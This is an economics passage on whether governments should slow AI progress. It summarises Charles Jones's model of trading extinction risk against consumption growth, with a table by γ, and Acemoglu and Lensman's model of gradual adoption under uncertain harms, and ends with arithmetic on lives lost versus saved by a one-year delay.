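The policies discussed so far take the speed of AI progress as given. Governments might also want to slow it down if AI could cause a catastrophe. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how large a risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

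In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life is initially worth six times as much as a year's consumption. Using AI for another year therefore brings a gain worth 10 per cent of a year's consumption and an expected loss worth 6 per cent, so it is worth going ahead. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to a year's consumption, and they should stop using AI once it is worth ten times as much.

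| γ | Years before stopping | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

With γ at 1, people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich, but with γ at 2, they would stop after less than five years. The annual risk matters just as much. If it were 2 per cent instead of 1, the expected loss would be 12 per cent of a year's consumption from the beginning, so people should never start.

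When γ is above 1, people's welfare has an upper limit, however wealthy they become. With γ at 2 and the same value of life, infinite consumption would raise the value of a year of life by only a sixth. So someone offered a single gamble between infinite wealth and extinction should refuse it if the chance of extinction is above 14 per cent.

Jones finds that people should accept more danger if AI also helps them live longer, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Suppose people have a 1 per cent chance of dying each year and discount the future by another 1 per cent a year. If AI halved their chance of dying, their remaining life would be worth a third more. They could then accept up to a 25 per cent chance of immediate extinction, even if AI made them no richer. This counts only the people taking the risk, so anyone who also cares about future generations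 should accept a much lower chance.

These results depend on risks that nobody can measure well, and the simplest version assumes that people must choose between using AI fully and stopping for good. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) instead models a society that can adopt a technology gradually and learn about its dangers along the way. Gradual adoption can be best when harms are uncertain and the people who profit don't bear all of them, according to the summary of the result in Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026).

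Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous and that, if it is, the danger has a 30 per cent chance of becoming apparent each year. After five years without any sign of trouble, the probability that it is dangerous falls to 4 per cent. A country that used it in only a few industries during those years would give up some income but avoid most of the damage if the technology proved dangerous. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption therefore usually starts slowly and speeds up. The best pace can be slower for a technology that improves faster, because a more powerful technology may also do more damage.

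People learn less from waiting if the dangers appear only when a technology is in wide use. Waiting also postpones any benefits. If AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, a one-year delay would leave output about 7 per cent lower in every later year of the boom than without the delay. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent 5 per cent of those deaths, each year of waiting would mean 3 million more deaths.

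But extinction would kill all 8 billion people alive today. If a one-year delay reduced the chance of extinction by 0.04 percentage points, it would save as many of them, on average, as would die because of the delay. The case for slowing down therefore depends more on how much the extra time would reduce the danger than on how large the danger is. A one-year delay could easily save more lives than it lost if researchers found out how to make AI safer in that time, but it might reduce the danger very little if one country paused while others went ahead.
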